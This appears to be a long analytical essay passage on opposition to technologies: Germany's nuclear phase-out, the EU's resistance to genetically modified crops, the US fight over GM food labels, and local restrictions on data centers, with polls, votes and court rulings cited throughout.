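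Jarvis and colleagues reply that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for these benefits to exceed the costs. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a severe accident would cost €500 billion and the phase-out closed ten reactors. To justify spending even €3 billion a year to avoid an accident, the chance of one among the ten reactors would have to be 0.6% a year, or about one accident per 1,700 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000.

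People may reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe that could empty a region for decades, and any estimate of the risk rests on only a few accidents. Waste is a weaker argument for closing reactors early. Germany still has no site for a permanent repository, but it needs one for the waste it already has, and early closure only reduces the amount to be stored.

Supporters also point out that carbon emissions from electricity fell after the last closures, by 24% according to a Greenpeace figure in heise online's *Bundestag: Dismantling of nuclear power plants will not be stopped*. This shows that Germany could cut emissions without reactors, but emissions might have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open. The most harmful part of the policy was probably closing the reactors first and allowing until 2038 to stop burning coal, which harms people every day even without an accident.

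### Public opinion changed, but the law did not

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 threatened Germany's gas supply and made many people reconsider the nuclear phase-out. That April, 53% wanted to suspend it, according to DW's *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (2022). The government, a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, moved the final closures from the end of 2022 to 15 April 2023. The CDU politician Mark Helfrich complained that a minority was forcing its ideology on the majority, and an FDP member of the governing coalition also wanted to keep the plants open, according to the American Nuclear Society's *German public supports nuclear power*.

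Two weeks after the last closures, the Bundestag rejected a bill against the phase-out by 551 votes to 64 (Bundestag, 2023). The bill came from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which the other parties refuse to cooperate. Many conservatives who had opposed the closures voted against it, so the vote is a poor measure of members' views on nuclear power.

Support for nuclear power outlasted the immediate energy crisis. In a March 2025 poll of 1,007 people reported by DW, 55% favoured a return to nuclear power and 36% opposed it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU, who took office that May, regrets the phase-out, but in March 2026 he called it "irreversible", as Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports. He governs with the SPD, which opposes nuclear power. To repeal the ban without the SPD, he would need the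 AfD's votes, which he has ruled out. Coalition government enabled a small anti-nuclear party to obtain the ban, and it now prevents repeal even though most of the public supports nuclear power.

In May 2026 every party except the AfD voted in committee against returning to nuclear power. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) records that the conservatives voted against it because dismantling was already well advanced and new plants in countries such as Britain had faced sharply rising costs and years of delay.

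The cost of reopening the old plants is disputed. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026), the AfD cited an industry association's estimate that restarting the most recently closed reactors would take about three years and cost €1 to €3 billion per plant. The Greens answered that this would amount to building new plants, and that the operators did not want to stop dismantling. But a group of former plant managers called a restart "technically feasible and sensible" in a letter to the government in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

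Each month of dismantling makes a restart harder, regardless of which side is right about what a restart would cost today. A November 2026 government report, summarised in the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026), found that the operators could meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years.

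## Genetically modified crops in Europe

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, traditionally by inserting a gene from another species. Most GM crops on the market either survive weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Farmers worldwide planted 134 million hectares of GM crops in 2009. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) puts the European Union's share at about 95,000 hectares, or 0.07%.

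Opponents of GM crops kept them out of most European fields without an EU-wide ban, whereas Germany's opponents of nuclear power needed an act of parliament to close the reactors. The EU's scientific advisers repeatedly judged GM crops to be as safe as ordinary varieties, and EU law allowed the authorities to approve any crop that passed the review. But supermarkets refused to stock GM food, and most ministers would not vote to approve the seed.

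### Mad cow disease and the first soya

Few Europeans had thought much about GM food before 1996, and some bought it happily. That summer, British shops sold tomato paste from the company Zeneca in cans labeled "genetically altered". It was cheaper than ordinary paste, and it outsold all its competitors, as Mohorčich recounts in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us...?* (2018).

In March 1996, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease (BSE). Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it left people with little trust in official reassurance about food. "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry," a woman in north London said that year about GM organisms.

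In the autumn, the first American cargoes containing Monsanto's GM soybeans reached European ports. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, and food companies put soya into thousands of products, from bread to chocolate. Shoppers therefore could not choose or avoid GM soya as they could Zeneca's tomato paste.

The table gives the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, from the Commission's Eurobarometer surveys.

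| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 22% | 22% |
| Italy | 51% | 42% | 42% | 24% |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 35% | 44% |

Support for GM food fell by 15 points in both France and Britain in three years, and by 28 in Greece. Austrians were hostile from the start, and Germans turned against GM food mostly after 1999, so the shocks of 1996 can't explain all of the opposition. Press attention probably contributed to it. The social psychologist George Gaskell, who led the 2010 survey, found that attitudes worsened where newspapers wrote more about GM food, whether or not the articles were negative.

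### Supermarkets as a chokepoint

In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Within about a year, nearly every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe had made a similar promise.

Mohorčich, drawing on a history by Rachel Schurman and William Munro, explains why the shops were such a good target. Two decades of mergers had left a few chains that competed fiercely on the quality of their food. Each feared losing customers to the others and was large enough to dictate terms to its suppliers. When a chain refused GM soya, the demand passed through food manufacturers and traders to farmers, some of them outside Europe, who then stopped buying the seed. In the United States, the grain handlers and processors were more concentrated than the shops, so pressure from shoppers did not reach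 as far up the supply chain. Even there, concern among restaurant chains was enough to drive the GM potato off the market.

Nobody in this chain had much reason to defend GM soya. Ordinary soya was still available, so supermarkets could drop the GM kind without their customers noticing any loss, and they risked protests if they kept it. The savings from GM soya went mostly to overseas farmers and seed companies. European retailers had also come to see Monsanto and its American rivals as arrogant, and those companies had done little to win them over.

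The retailers removed GM ingredients from bread and ready meals, but most went on selling meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed. Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for its livestock, most of it GM, and replacing all of that would have been expensive.

### How governments stopped the approvals

An EU law of 1990 required the same approval procedure for every plant made by genetic engineering, whether the change made a tomato ripen slowly or a cotton plant resist weevils. A company applied in one member state, whose experts reviewed the crop and passed the file to the other governments. If any of them objected, the EU's scientific committees gave an opinion and the governments voted. If the governments could not agree to approve or reject the crop, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided.

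In January 1997 the Commission used this power to approve an insect-resistant maize that only the French government had supported. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy promptly banned it. The law allowed temporary national bans in response to new evidence of risk, a requirement the three governments interpreted loosely.

Opponents then learned to stall approvals. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg raised objections and asked for more data on application after application, while Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth found scientists and papers to support them. The companies' applications were easy to challenge. One activist told Schurman and Munro that they were "really quite sketchy" because the companies expected no trouble. By late 1998 approvals had stopped.

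In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of GM products until the EU had rules on labelling them and tracing them through the food chain. Approval needed 62 of the governments' 87 weighted votes, so 26 votes could prevent it, and the five countries had 30. Without France, which had supported biotechnology two years earlier, they would have had 20, too few to block an approval on their own.

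The Commission could still have approved crops on its own, as it had in 1997, but it chose not to because another round of national bans would have followed. The resulting moratorium, which no legislature had passed, lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import as food but not for planting.

### Austria's coalition

In spring 1996, the year after Austria joined the EU, a research company there planted GM potatoes before it had permission. The scandal gave campaigners an opportunity. In April 1997, 1.2 million people, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food, the release of GM organisms and patents on life. The country's best-selling tabloid, the *Kronen Zeitung*, campaigned for the petition.

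In Austria, environmentalists worried that genetically modified crops would harm insects and wild plants, and consumer groups wanted to know what was in the food. Small alpine farmers, who can't compete with large farms on price, wanted to keep selling on quality. Nationalists objected to the EU and American companies deciding what Austrians ate. Every party, from the Greens to the nationalist Freedom Party, took up the cause, so party loyalty did not split this left-right alliance, and no government had anything to gain by changing course.

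The Commission tried several times to make Austria lift its bans, because the Commission's scientific advisers had found no new evidence to justify them. The other governments voted to let Austria keep the bans, most recently in 2009, when 22 of 27 supported it. Some of those governments did not object to GM maize themselves, but they lost nothing by supporting Austria and might want the same freedom one day.

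The coalition against GM crops now also includes companies that make money from staying GM-free. Austrian food companies and retailers set up a "GM-free" label in 1997, and the country's dairies later switched to GM-free feed. The label's trade body, ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), still lobbies for strict rules. Its members charge for a distinction that would disappear if GM crops became ordinary.

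### Labels and the trade ruling

The new labelling and tracing rules applied from April 2004, years before the United States had a national labelling law. Food needed a label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from a GM crop, even if no laboratory could detect the difference, as with refined soya oil. Every company in the supply chain had to record what it bought and pass the information on. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed were exempt.

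The rules met the five governments' stated condition for ending the moratorium. They were also meant to let shoppers choose for themselves, but supermarkets expected customers to read the label as a warning, so stores kept avoiding GM ingredients. Labelled food remained rare, which left shoppers with almost no choice.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had imposed an undeclared moratorium on approvals from 1999 to 2003, causing "undue delay". It also found that nine national bans, in six countries including Austria, were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether Europe's approval law was too strict.

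The complainants won the case but gained little. By then the EU was approving imports again, and Canada and Argentina settled. The United States kept the right to retaliate with tariffs but never used it. Tariffs could not have put GM food back in shops, though they might have changed a minister's vote.

### Passing the review and losing the vote

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which began work in 2002, assesses whether a particular GM crop is riskier than its ordinary counterpart. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects spanning 25 years and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The technique alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse a crop, although individual GM crops can still cause harm. For instance, American farmers who relied on one weedkiller ended up with weeds that resist it.

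The case of a maize called 1507 shows that a favourable review could achieve little. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have it grown in Europe, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. The Commission delayed for so long that an EU court ruled in 2013 that it had failed to act. In February 2014, 19 of 28 governments opposed the maize, but under weighted voting that was too few to reject it. The Commission could then have approved it, but did not.

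In 2010 the European Commission approved BASF's Amflora potato, which produced starch for paper mills, more than 13 years after the first application. BASF gave up on it in 2012 for lack of demand, and in 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had skipped a step in the procedure.

Imports of GM crops fared better than cultivation. National governments could not reach a majority for imports either, but the Commission approved dozens of GM varieties for food and feed on its own authority, because livestock farmers needed cheap soya. No comparable group needed GM seed. Insect-resistant maize protects against a pest that does serious damage mainly in warmer regions such as north-eastern Spain, where farmers do plant the maize.

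Ministers are entitled to refuse a safe product that their voters do not want. But until 2015, EU law let them refuse a genetically modified crop only on grounds of risk, so they presented political objections as scientific ones. France first banned Monsanto's MON 810 maize in 2008, and its highest administrative court twice overturned bans on the crop for lack of evidence.

A 2015 directive ended this pretence by allowing governments to ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. By that autumn, 19 of the 28 member states had opted out for all or part of their territory. The directive made refusals more honest, but it also meant that safety data could no longer persuade a country to lift its ban. Governments kept obstructing crops for the rest of the EU, although the Commission had hoped they would stop once they could ban them at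 home. MON 810, approved in 1998, is still the only GM crop that farmers can legally grow in the EU.

### Why Europeans accept GM medicine

In the Commission's 2010 survey, 61% of people in the EU opposed encouraging GM food and 23% supported it. Yet 64% approved of gene therapy, which treats inherited disease by altering a patient's genes, and 68% approved of stem cell research. More than half also expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next 20 years. So most Europeans did not oppose genetic engineering in general.

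The usual explanation for why Europeans accept genetically modified (GM) medicine more readily than GM crops is that they can see what the medicine is for. GM yeast and bacteria make most of the world's insulin, and diabetics know they need it. Soybeans that tolerate weedkiller save American farmers money but don't improve the margarine that European shoppers buy.

This is partly right, but the survey questions exaggerate the gap between support for gene therapy and support for GM food. For gene therapy, 52% of respondents approved "as long as this is regulated by strict laws", and only 11% approved without special laws. The question about GM food didn't offer the option of approval under strict laws, which some opponents might have chosen.

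The same survey also covered apples that resist disease and so need less pesticide, which benefits the people who eat them. Of those with an opinion, 33% were in favour when the resistance gene came from a bacterium or an animal, only 6 points more than for GM food in general. Support was 55% when the gene came from a wild crab apple. The source of the gene therefore mattered much more than the promise of less pesticide. Although less pesticide is a small benefit compared with a cure for an inherited disease, a company that advertises its product's benefits may still find that people object to how it made the product.

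More education would not have solved the problem either. People with science degrees were more favourable than others, but most of them still did not support GM food. The belief that the food was unsafe, which persisted despite the favourable reviews, was by far the strongest predictor of opposition.

### What Europe gave up

GM crops are still rare in Europe. Spain and Portugal grow almost all of them, and by 2023 their GM maize covered about 50,000 hectares, roughly half the area planted across the EU in 2009.

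How much Europe lost by forgoing GM crops is disputed. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in poor countries, where farmers have fewer other ways to control pests. Critics reply that western Europe, without the technology, has raised its maize yields about as fast as the United States. Both can be true, and together they suggest that a typical European farm lost something, but not a large amount.

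GM crop research in Europe suffered early, with applications for field trials in the EU falling by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for the European market. The following year, Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe. Seed companies would have done much of their testing in the Americas anyway, because most of their customers are there. European companies also did not abandon the technology. In 2018 Germany's Bayer bought Monsanto, the best-known GM seed company in the world, although Germany bans the cultivation of Monsanto's GM crops.

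### Effects in Africa

In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Officials feared that the maize could harm people's health, and that farmers would plant it and Europe would then reject Zambian produce. Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize after it was milled, since milled grain cannot be planted.

Mohorčich describes two ways Europe's dispute over GM crops spread to poorer countries. Exporters feared losing European customers, and some governments reasoned that if Europeans thought GM food was unsafe, something must be wrong with it. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in his 2008 book *Starved for Science* that European aid agencies, campaigners and importers had kept a useful technology from African farmers. His critics answer that African governments had their own reasons for not adopting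 GM crops, and that companies had designed the available crops for large American farms.

Kenya's experience supports Paarlberg's argument. It banned GM imports in 2012 after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted until 2022. Paarlberg's critics can point to Burkina Faso, which adopted GM cotton in 2008 and dropped it about eight years later because the fibres were shorter and sold for less, not because of European fears. South Africa has grown GM maize for more than two decades while trading heavily with Europe. European opposition probably delayed GM crops in several African countries, but it did not determine the outcome across the continent, and no one has a reliable estimate of the harvests lost.

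### The rules on new genomic techniques

Since 2012 scientists have been able to use CRISPR to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding anything from another species. The result may be identical to a mutation that could occur naturally. In July 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that such plants fall under the GM law, which meant they needed the same approvals, labels and votes as other GM crops.

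In 2023, the Commission proposed separate rules for plants produced with what EU officials call new genomic techniques (NGTs). Governments and the European Parliament adopted the rules in 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the rules divide these plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
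| **Which plants** | Limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| **GM risk assessment and approval** | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | Yes |
| **Label** | On seed bags only | On seed and food |
| **Use in organic farming** | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **National bans on cultivation** | No special right to ban | Allowed |

Greenpeace and two allied groups in Hungary say 94% of the plants covered could qualify for category 1, according to Ancsy (2026), in *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben*. But a plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes its own insecticide can never qualify, however small the change to its DNA. Those two traits made the first GM crops notorious, so the old argument over GM crops still shapes a law that is supposed to regulate plants according to what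 they are rather than how breeders made them. Animals and microorganisms get no easier route, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*.

This time the product had defenders. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European organisations from across the food chain welcomed the law. Supporters talked about drought-tolerant maize and low-gluten wheat, which are easier to sell to farmers and shoppers than crops that resist an American weedkiller. Patents had replaced safety as the chief obstacle. News.at's *EU-Parlament stimmt über Lockerungen für Neue Gentechnik ab* (2026) reports that they were the main dispute between governments, most of which wanted to allow them on the new plants.

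The old coalition is smaller but still active. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), the organic farmers' association, notes that Austria voted against the rules. In 2010, however, a majority of Austrians with an opinion had supported the crab-apple gene, a change of the kind the rules now cover. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that in September 2026 Slovakia asked the EU's highest court to annul the regulation, and that German organic plant breeders brought their own case. Slovakia was one of only six EU countries growing GM crops in 2009. Britain has had a similar dispute since leaving the EU. In June 2026 its High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in dropping mandatory labels for gene-edited plants, according to the campaigners' account in GMWatch's *Review 606*.

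According to the European Commission, the regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the GM rules cover these plants until then. If the courts let it stand, breeders will by then have waited ten years since the 2018 ruling and nearly thirty since the approvals stopped. Crops with genes from other species will still need the governments' votes.

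## Genetically modified food labels in the United States

About nine in ten Americans have said in polls that they want labels on genetically modified (GM) food. A national label became compulsory in 2022, but the requirement left out many of the most common GM ingredients, and farmers kept planting GM varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soya land. The American campaign mostly changed what companies print on packages, whereas opponents in Europe had kept most GM crops from being grown there.

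### The crops came first

Soybeans that tolerate weedkiller covered 17% of America's soybean area in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. Insect-resistant maize spread more slowly, from 8% of the maize area in 1997 to 87% in 2025. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025* (2026) reports that all genetically modified maize covered 92% of the maize area and weedkiller-tolerant soybeans 95% of the soybean area, both slightly less than the year before.

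Few shoppers noticed the change, because most of the harvest became animal feed, oil, starch and syrup, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require a label. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 88% favoured labels and a 2018 survey in which 49% thought GM food less healthy than other food. Many people who wanted a label evidently had no strong objection to the food, and poll questions about labels rarely mention a cost.

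### County bans in California

Some early opponents wanted to stop the crops themselves. In March 2004, voters in Mendocino County, north of San Francisco, approved the first county ban on growing GM crops. Trinity and Marin counties followed that year, but voters in Butte, Humboldt and San Luis Obispo counties rejected bans in November.

Mendocino is best known for wine grapes, and nobody was selling GM vines, so its ban cost local farmers almost nothing and prevented almost no GM planting. More than a dozen states, many with large farm industries, soon passed laws that barred their counties from regulating seed. California did not, and its county bans remained in force, but they were far from the Midwest, where farmers grow most GM maize and soya.

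### Proposition 37

In 2012 campaigners put Proposition 37 to California's voters. It would have required labels on GM food and stopped companies from marketing it as "natural". The measure began with more than two-to-one support, according to Food Safety News' *GM Food Labeling in California Goes Down in Defeat* (2012). It lost narrowly, with 51.4% voting no and 48.6% voting yes in the final count (*Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling*, 2012).

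Opponents of the measure spent about $45 million and supporters about $9 million, according to Scientific American's *Fight to Know*. That is roughly $7 for each "no" vote and $1.50 for each "yes". The Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?* lists the largest donors against the measure as the seed companies Monsanto ($8.1 million) and DuPont ($5.4 million). The largest donors in favour were the Organic Consumers Association ($1.7 million) and Mercola.com, a seller of health products ($1.1 million). One opposing committee called itself the Coalition Against the Costly Food Labeling Proposition, so its main argument, cost, appeared on the ballot paperwork.

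The opponents' money probably mattered in so close a vote, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Support for ballot measures often falls once voters hear any case against them. Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of how each California precinct voted. Their model implied that labels would win a majority in only three states (Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont) and the District of Columbia. The model extrapolates from one campaign in which opponents had five times as much money, so it may understate support elsewhere. Still, voters narrowly rejected labels in Washington State in 2013 and, by 837 votes, in Oregon in 2014. Colorado voters also rejected them in 2014.

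### Vermont goes first

Legislatures were more willing than voters to require labels. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws in 2013, but both laws depended on other states acting too. Connecticut's would take effect only if four other states, including a neighbour, passed similar laws and those states together had more than 20 million people. Neither state's conditions were met, so neither law took effect.

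In April 2014 Vermont's legislators passed a labelling law with no such condition, by 114 votes to 30 in the House and 28 to 2 in the Senate. From 1 July 2016, any food sold in Vermont that contained more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight had to be labelled as such on the package, or the company selling it would pay $1,000 a day for each product. A manufacturer with 100 unlabelled products would owe $36.5 million a year, in a state with about 0.2% of the country's population. The Grocery Manufacturers Association asked a federal court to halt the law, and in April 2015 the judge refused.

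### From patchwork to preemption

If three states each require different wording on a cereal box, a company that sells the same cereal in every state can print four boxes and keep them apart in warehouses that serve several states. It can also stop selling in those three states, or use one box everywhere that satisfies the strictest rule. UC Davis School of Law's *California's Proposition 37* suggested that food sellers might change all their products to suit California rather than make separate labels for it. Vermont has far fewer shoppers than California, but in March 2016 General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo announced that they would label GM food nationwide.

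One strict state can therefore set the rule for the whole country, and a second state with a conflicting rule makes compliance harder. Companies that had opposed all regulation then have a reason to ask Congress for a single federal standard that overrides the states. AI companies have made a similar case against state AI laws.

A federal standard tends to be weaker than the strictest state's because bargaining in Congress includes groups that state could ignore. Vermont has many dairy farms and organic growers but no seed industry or corn belt. In Congress, the food industry could bargain with senators from farm states, and supporters of labels had a reason to settle because most states required no label at all.

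The industry first sought a federal law that would override state labeling laws without requiring any label itself. In July 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned compulsory GM labels and set up a voluntary "non-GMO" one. The bill failed in the Senate, as did a second voluntary scheme in March 2016. As Vermont's deadline approached, senators negotiated a compulsory but milder standard. President Obama signed it at the end of July, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, and it immediately overrode that law. Without Vermont's law, Congress would probably not have made labels compulsory.

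### What the campaigners got

| | Vermont's law | Federal rule, compulsory from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | One state | All states |
| **Form of disclosure** | Words on the package | Words, a symbol, a QR code or a text-message service |
| **Highly refined ingredients, such as oil and sugar from GM crops** | Label required | Exempt if the modified genetic material was undetectable |
| **GM content allowed without a label** | Up to 0.9% of the food's weight | Up to 5% of each ingredient, but only if unintended |
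| **Enforcement** | Fines | Audits of company records, with no fines or recalls |

Campaigners gained a nationwide disclosure rule, which they had failed to win from the FDA. But USDA required the less familiar word "bioengineered" instead of plain terms such as "genetically engineered". Campaigners also could no longer win different rules from individual states, because the 2016 law forbids any state labelling requirement that is not identical to the federal one. They lost time as well, since the federal rule became compulsory five and a half years after Vermont's law had lapsed.

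The exemption for refined ingredients weakened the label more than any other part of the rule. Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) estimates that refined products such as soda and cooking oil make up about 70% of GM food ingredients. The center represented the rule's challengers in court, so it has an interest in a high figure, but oil and syrup are clearly among the main uses of these crops.

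Even a perfect labeling rule would not have required any company to make its seed safer or take a crop off the market.

### Court rulings on the disclosure rule

Organic retailers and campaign groups sued USDA in 2020. USDA had concluded from a study ordered by Congress that shoppers could not adequately use QR codes. It still let companies keep using a code alone, and added the text-message option. In 2022 a federal district judge in California found both options unlawful but left them in force.

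The Ninth Circuit went further than the lower court in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025). The 2016 law covers food that "contains" modified genetic material, and USDA had treated undetectable material as absent. The judges pointed out that a test can find only amounts above its detection limit. Under USDA's rule, a refiner could keep its exemption even after a better test found the material. The judges also ordered the lower court to strike down the QR and text-message disclosure options, but they upheld the word "bioengineered".

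On 3 August 2026 the district judge declared the QR, text-message and refined-food provisions void from 1 January 2028, rejecting USDA's request to wait until 2029. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, expects the decision to affect crisps, sodas and other products made with refined maize oil or sugar.

The victory may not last, because the Ninth Circuit also held that USDA may set a minimum amount of GM material below which food needs no label. If USDA set that threshold at the detection limit of a standard laboratory test, much refined food could go unlabeled again, this time lawfully. By late August USDA had not sent a draft rule to the White House budget office for review, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). The campaigners now hope for help from the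 "Make America Healthy Again" movement around Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which dislikes ultraprocessed food and pesticides. However, the Center for Food Safety complains that many promised actions have not followed.

### Did labels make people more hostile?

The food industry had long feared that shoppers would read a GM label as a warning. Vermont offered a rare chance to check. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected in three rounds before labels became compulsory there and two rounds afterwards. They compared average hostility on a five-point scale, where a higher score means more opposition or concern:

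effect of labels = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (rest of country after − rest of country before)

= (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) = −0.281

Subtracting the national change removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country equally. When Kolodinsky and Lusk also allowed Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends, the estimated fall in opposition grew to 0.594 points, which they describe as a 19% reduction. They suggest that labels may give people a sense of control. In Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018), Kolodinsky concluded that simple labels "will not scare consumers away".

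The 19% figure is less certain than that conclusion. It assumes that opposition in Vermont, which had been rising before the labels, would have kept rising. The calculation also divides the fall by the level of opposition after labelling. Dividing it by the level expected without labels gives 16%. The individual rounds give even stronger reason for doubt. Vermont scored 3.74 in March 2014, 4.01 in March 2016 and 3.72 in March 2017, while the rest of the country scored 3.19 in 2014 and 2017 and very slightly less in 2016. Labels may only have ended a temporary rise in hostility that came with the argument over the law.

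The two surveys also used different questions. Vermonters said by phone whether they supported GM ingredients in food, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that GM food would harm their health in the next two weeks. The method works only if answers to both questions would have moved in parallel without the labels.

Sales figures avoid these problems, and they suggest that the campaigns, rather than the labels, changed what people bought. Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereals, using Google searches to measure local interest in GM food. Local interest accounted for about a third of the take-up of new cereals with a voluntary "non-GMO" label. The 17 cereals that arrived during peaks in state campaigns had an average market share of 0.65%, compared with an estimated 0.46% without the extra attention. Vermont's compulsory labels then had no detectable effect on demand,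 probably because shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food were already looking for the voluntary label.

Small print may have helped, since Adalja and colleagues note that the compulsory labels were inconspicuous and that companies did little to publicise them. A large warning might have had a different effect. But both studies are evidence against the industry's fear, and the sales study suggests that the industry's fight against labels drew more attention to GM food than the labels did.

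### Why the outcome differed from Europe's

Timing explains much of the difference. European supermarkets dropped GM soya soon after it arrived, while ordinary soya was still easy to buy. By 2014, when Vermont passed its law, only 6% of American soybean land grew soya without the weedkiller-tolerance trait, so most brands could print a label far more easily than they could change their recipes.

Weedkiller-tolerant seed made weed control simpler, which gave American farmers a reason to defend the crops, whereas few European farmers had needed GM seed. The American farmers were also organised, and the American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar-beet associations joined the labelling lawsuit on the government's side.

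American opponents also had fewer ways to block a crop. European ministers voted on each new crop and could stall it for years, while U.S. officials reviewed crops without such a vote. Since 1992, the FDA had treated most GM food much like other food. Opponents had to bring the issue to a vote themselves through ballot measures and state bills, usually on labels rather than planting.

Most Americans also cared too little about labels to demand them. In 1995, 73% of them supported GM technology, according to Mohorčich, and the country had no recent scandal comparable to mad cow disease. People could favour labels in a poll without changing what they bought or asking candidates about the issue.

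American opponents of GM food had more success where a few large buyers could refuse a crop. Mohorčich finds that companies were much more likely to abandon GM foods that people eat directly than crops grown for processing or animal feed. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004, after farmers worried that buyers in Japan and Europe would reject it.

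## Local opposition to data centers in the United States

Opponents of data centers have a way to block them almost everywhere in the United States, because a company can't build without permission to use the land, whereas American opponents of genetically modified food had few ways to block a crop. By October 2026 local governments had adopted about 600 restrictions on data centers, most of them that year, and in November voters went against data centers in almost every local ballot measure on them. Yet construction reached a record in the first half of 2026. Opposition is probably reducing the computing capacity being added in the country by between 2% and 10%.

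### Where opponents can stop a project

The main opportunity to block a data center comes when local officials decide whether to rezone the land or grant building permits. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) explains that companies often negotiate confidentially over the site, infrastructure and tax breaks before that decision. In Waterloo, Iowa, the city had promised a developer lower taxes and a site for one dollar before residents found out. Residents then pressed the council to adopt a pause on data centers, and it did.

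Opponents have limited time to stop a data center because a permit generally lets the developer build under the rules in force when officials issued it. A later restriction therefore often doesn't apply to the project that prompted it. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of at least 20 megawatts (MW), enough electricity for roughly 16,000 homes, but allowed two projects already in the permit process to go ahead. Independence, Missouri, likewise exempted a large project that it was already reviewing.

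### What residents object to

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used an AI model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. Among the arguments against, 43% concerned electricity, water and other resources, and 34% concerned secrecy and disputes over how officials choose sites. The ratio overstates opposition because the researchers counted as opposed any post that raised concerns about water or costs, and even news reports of a rejected data center. The study is therefore more useful for identifying opponents' concerns than for estimating how common opposition is.

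The complaint about secrecy is well founded, as Waterloo shows, but whether data centers raise other people's power bills depends on the local grid. A large new customer can lower those bills by sharing the fixed cost of power lines, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price rises between 2019 and 2024. But where power stations are scarce, extra demand raises the price for everyone. In the grid region from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor blamed existing and expected data centers for about $9 billion of the cost of securing enough power stations for one year.

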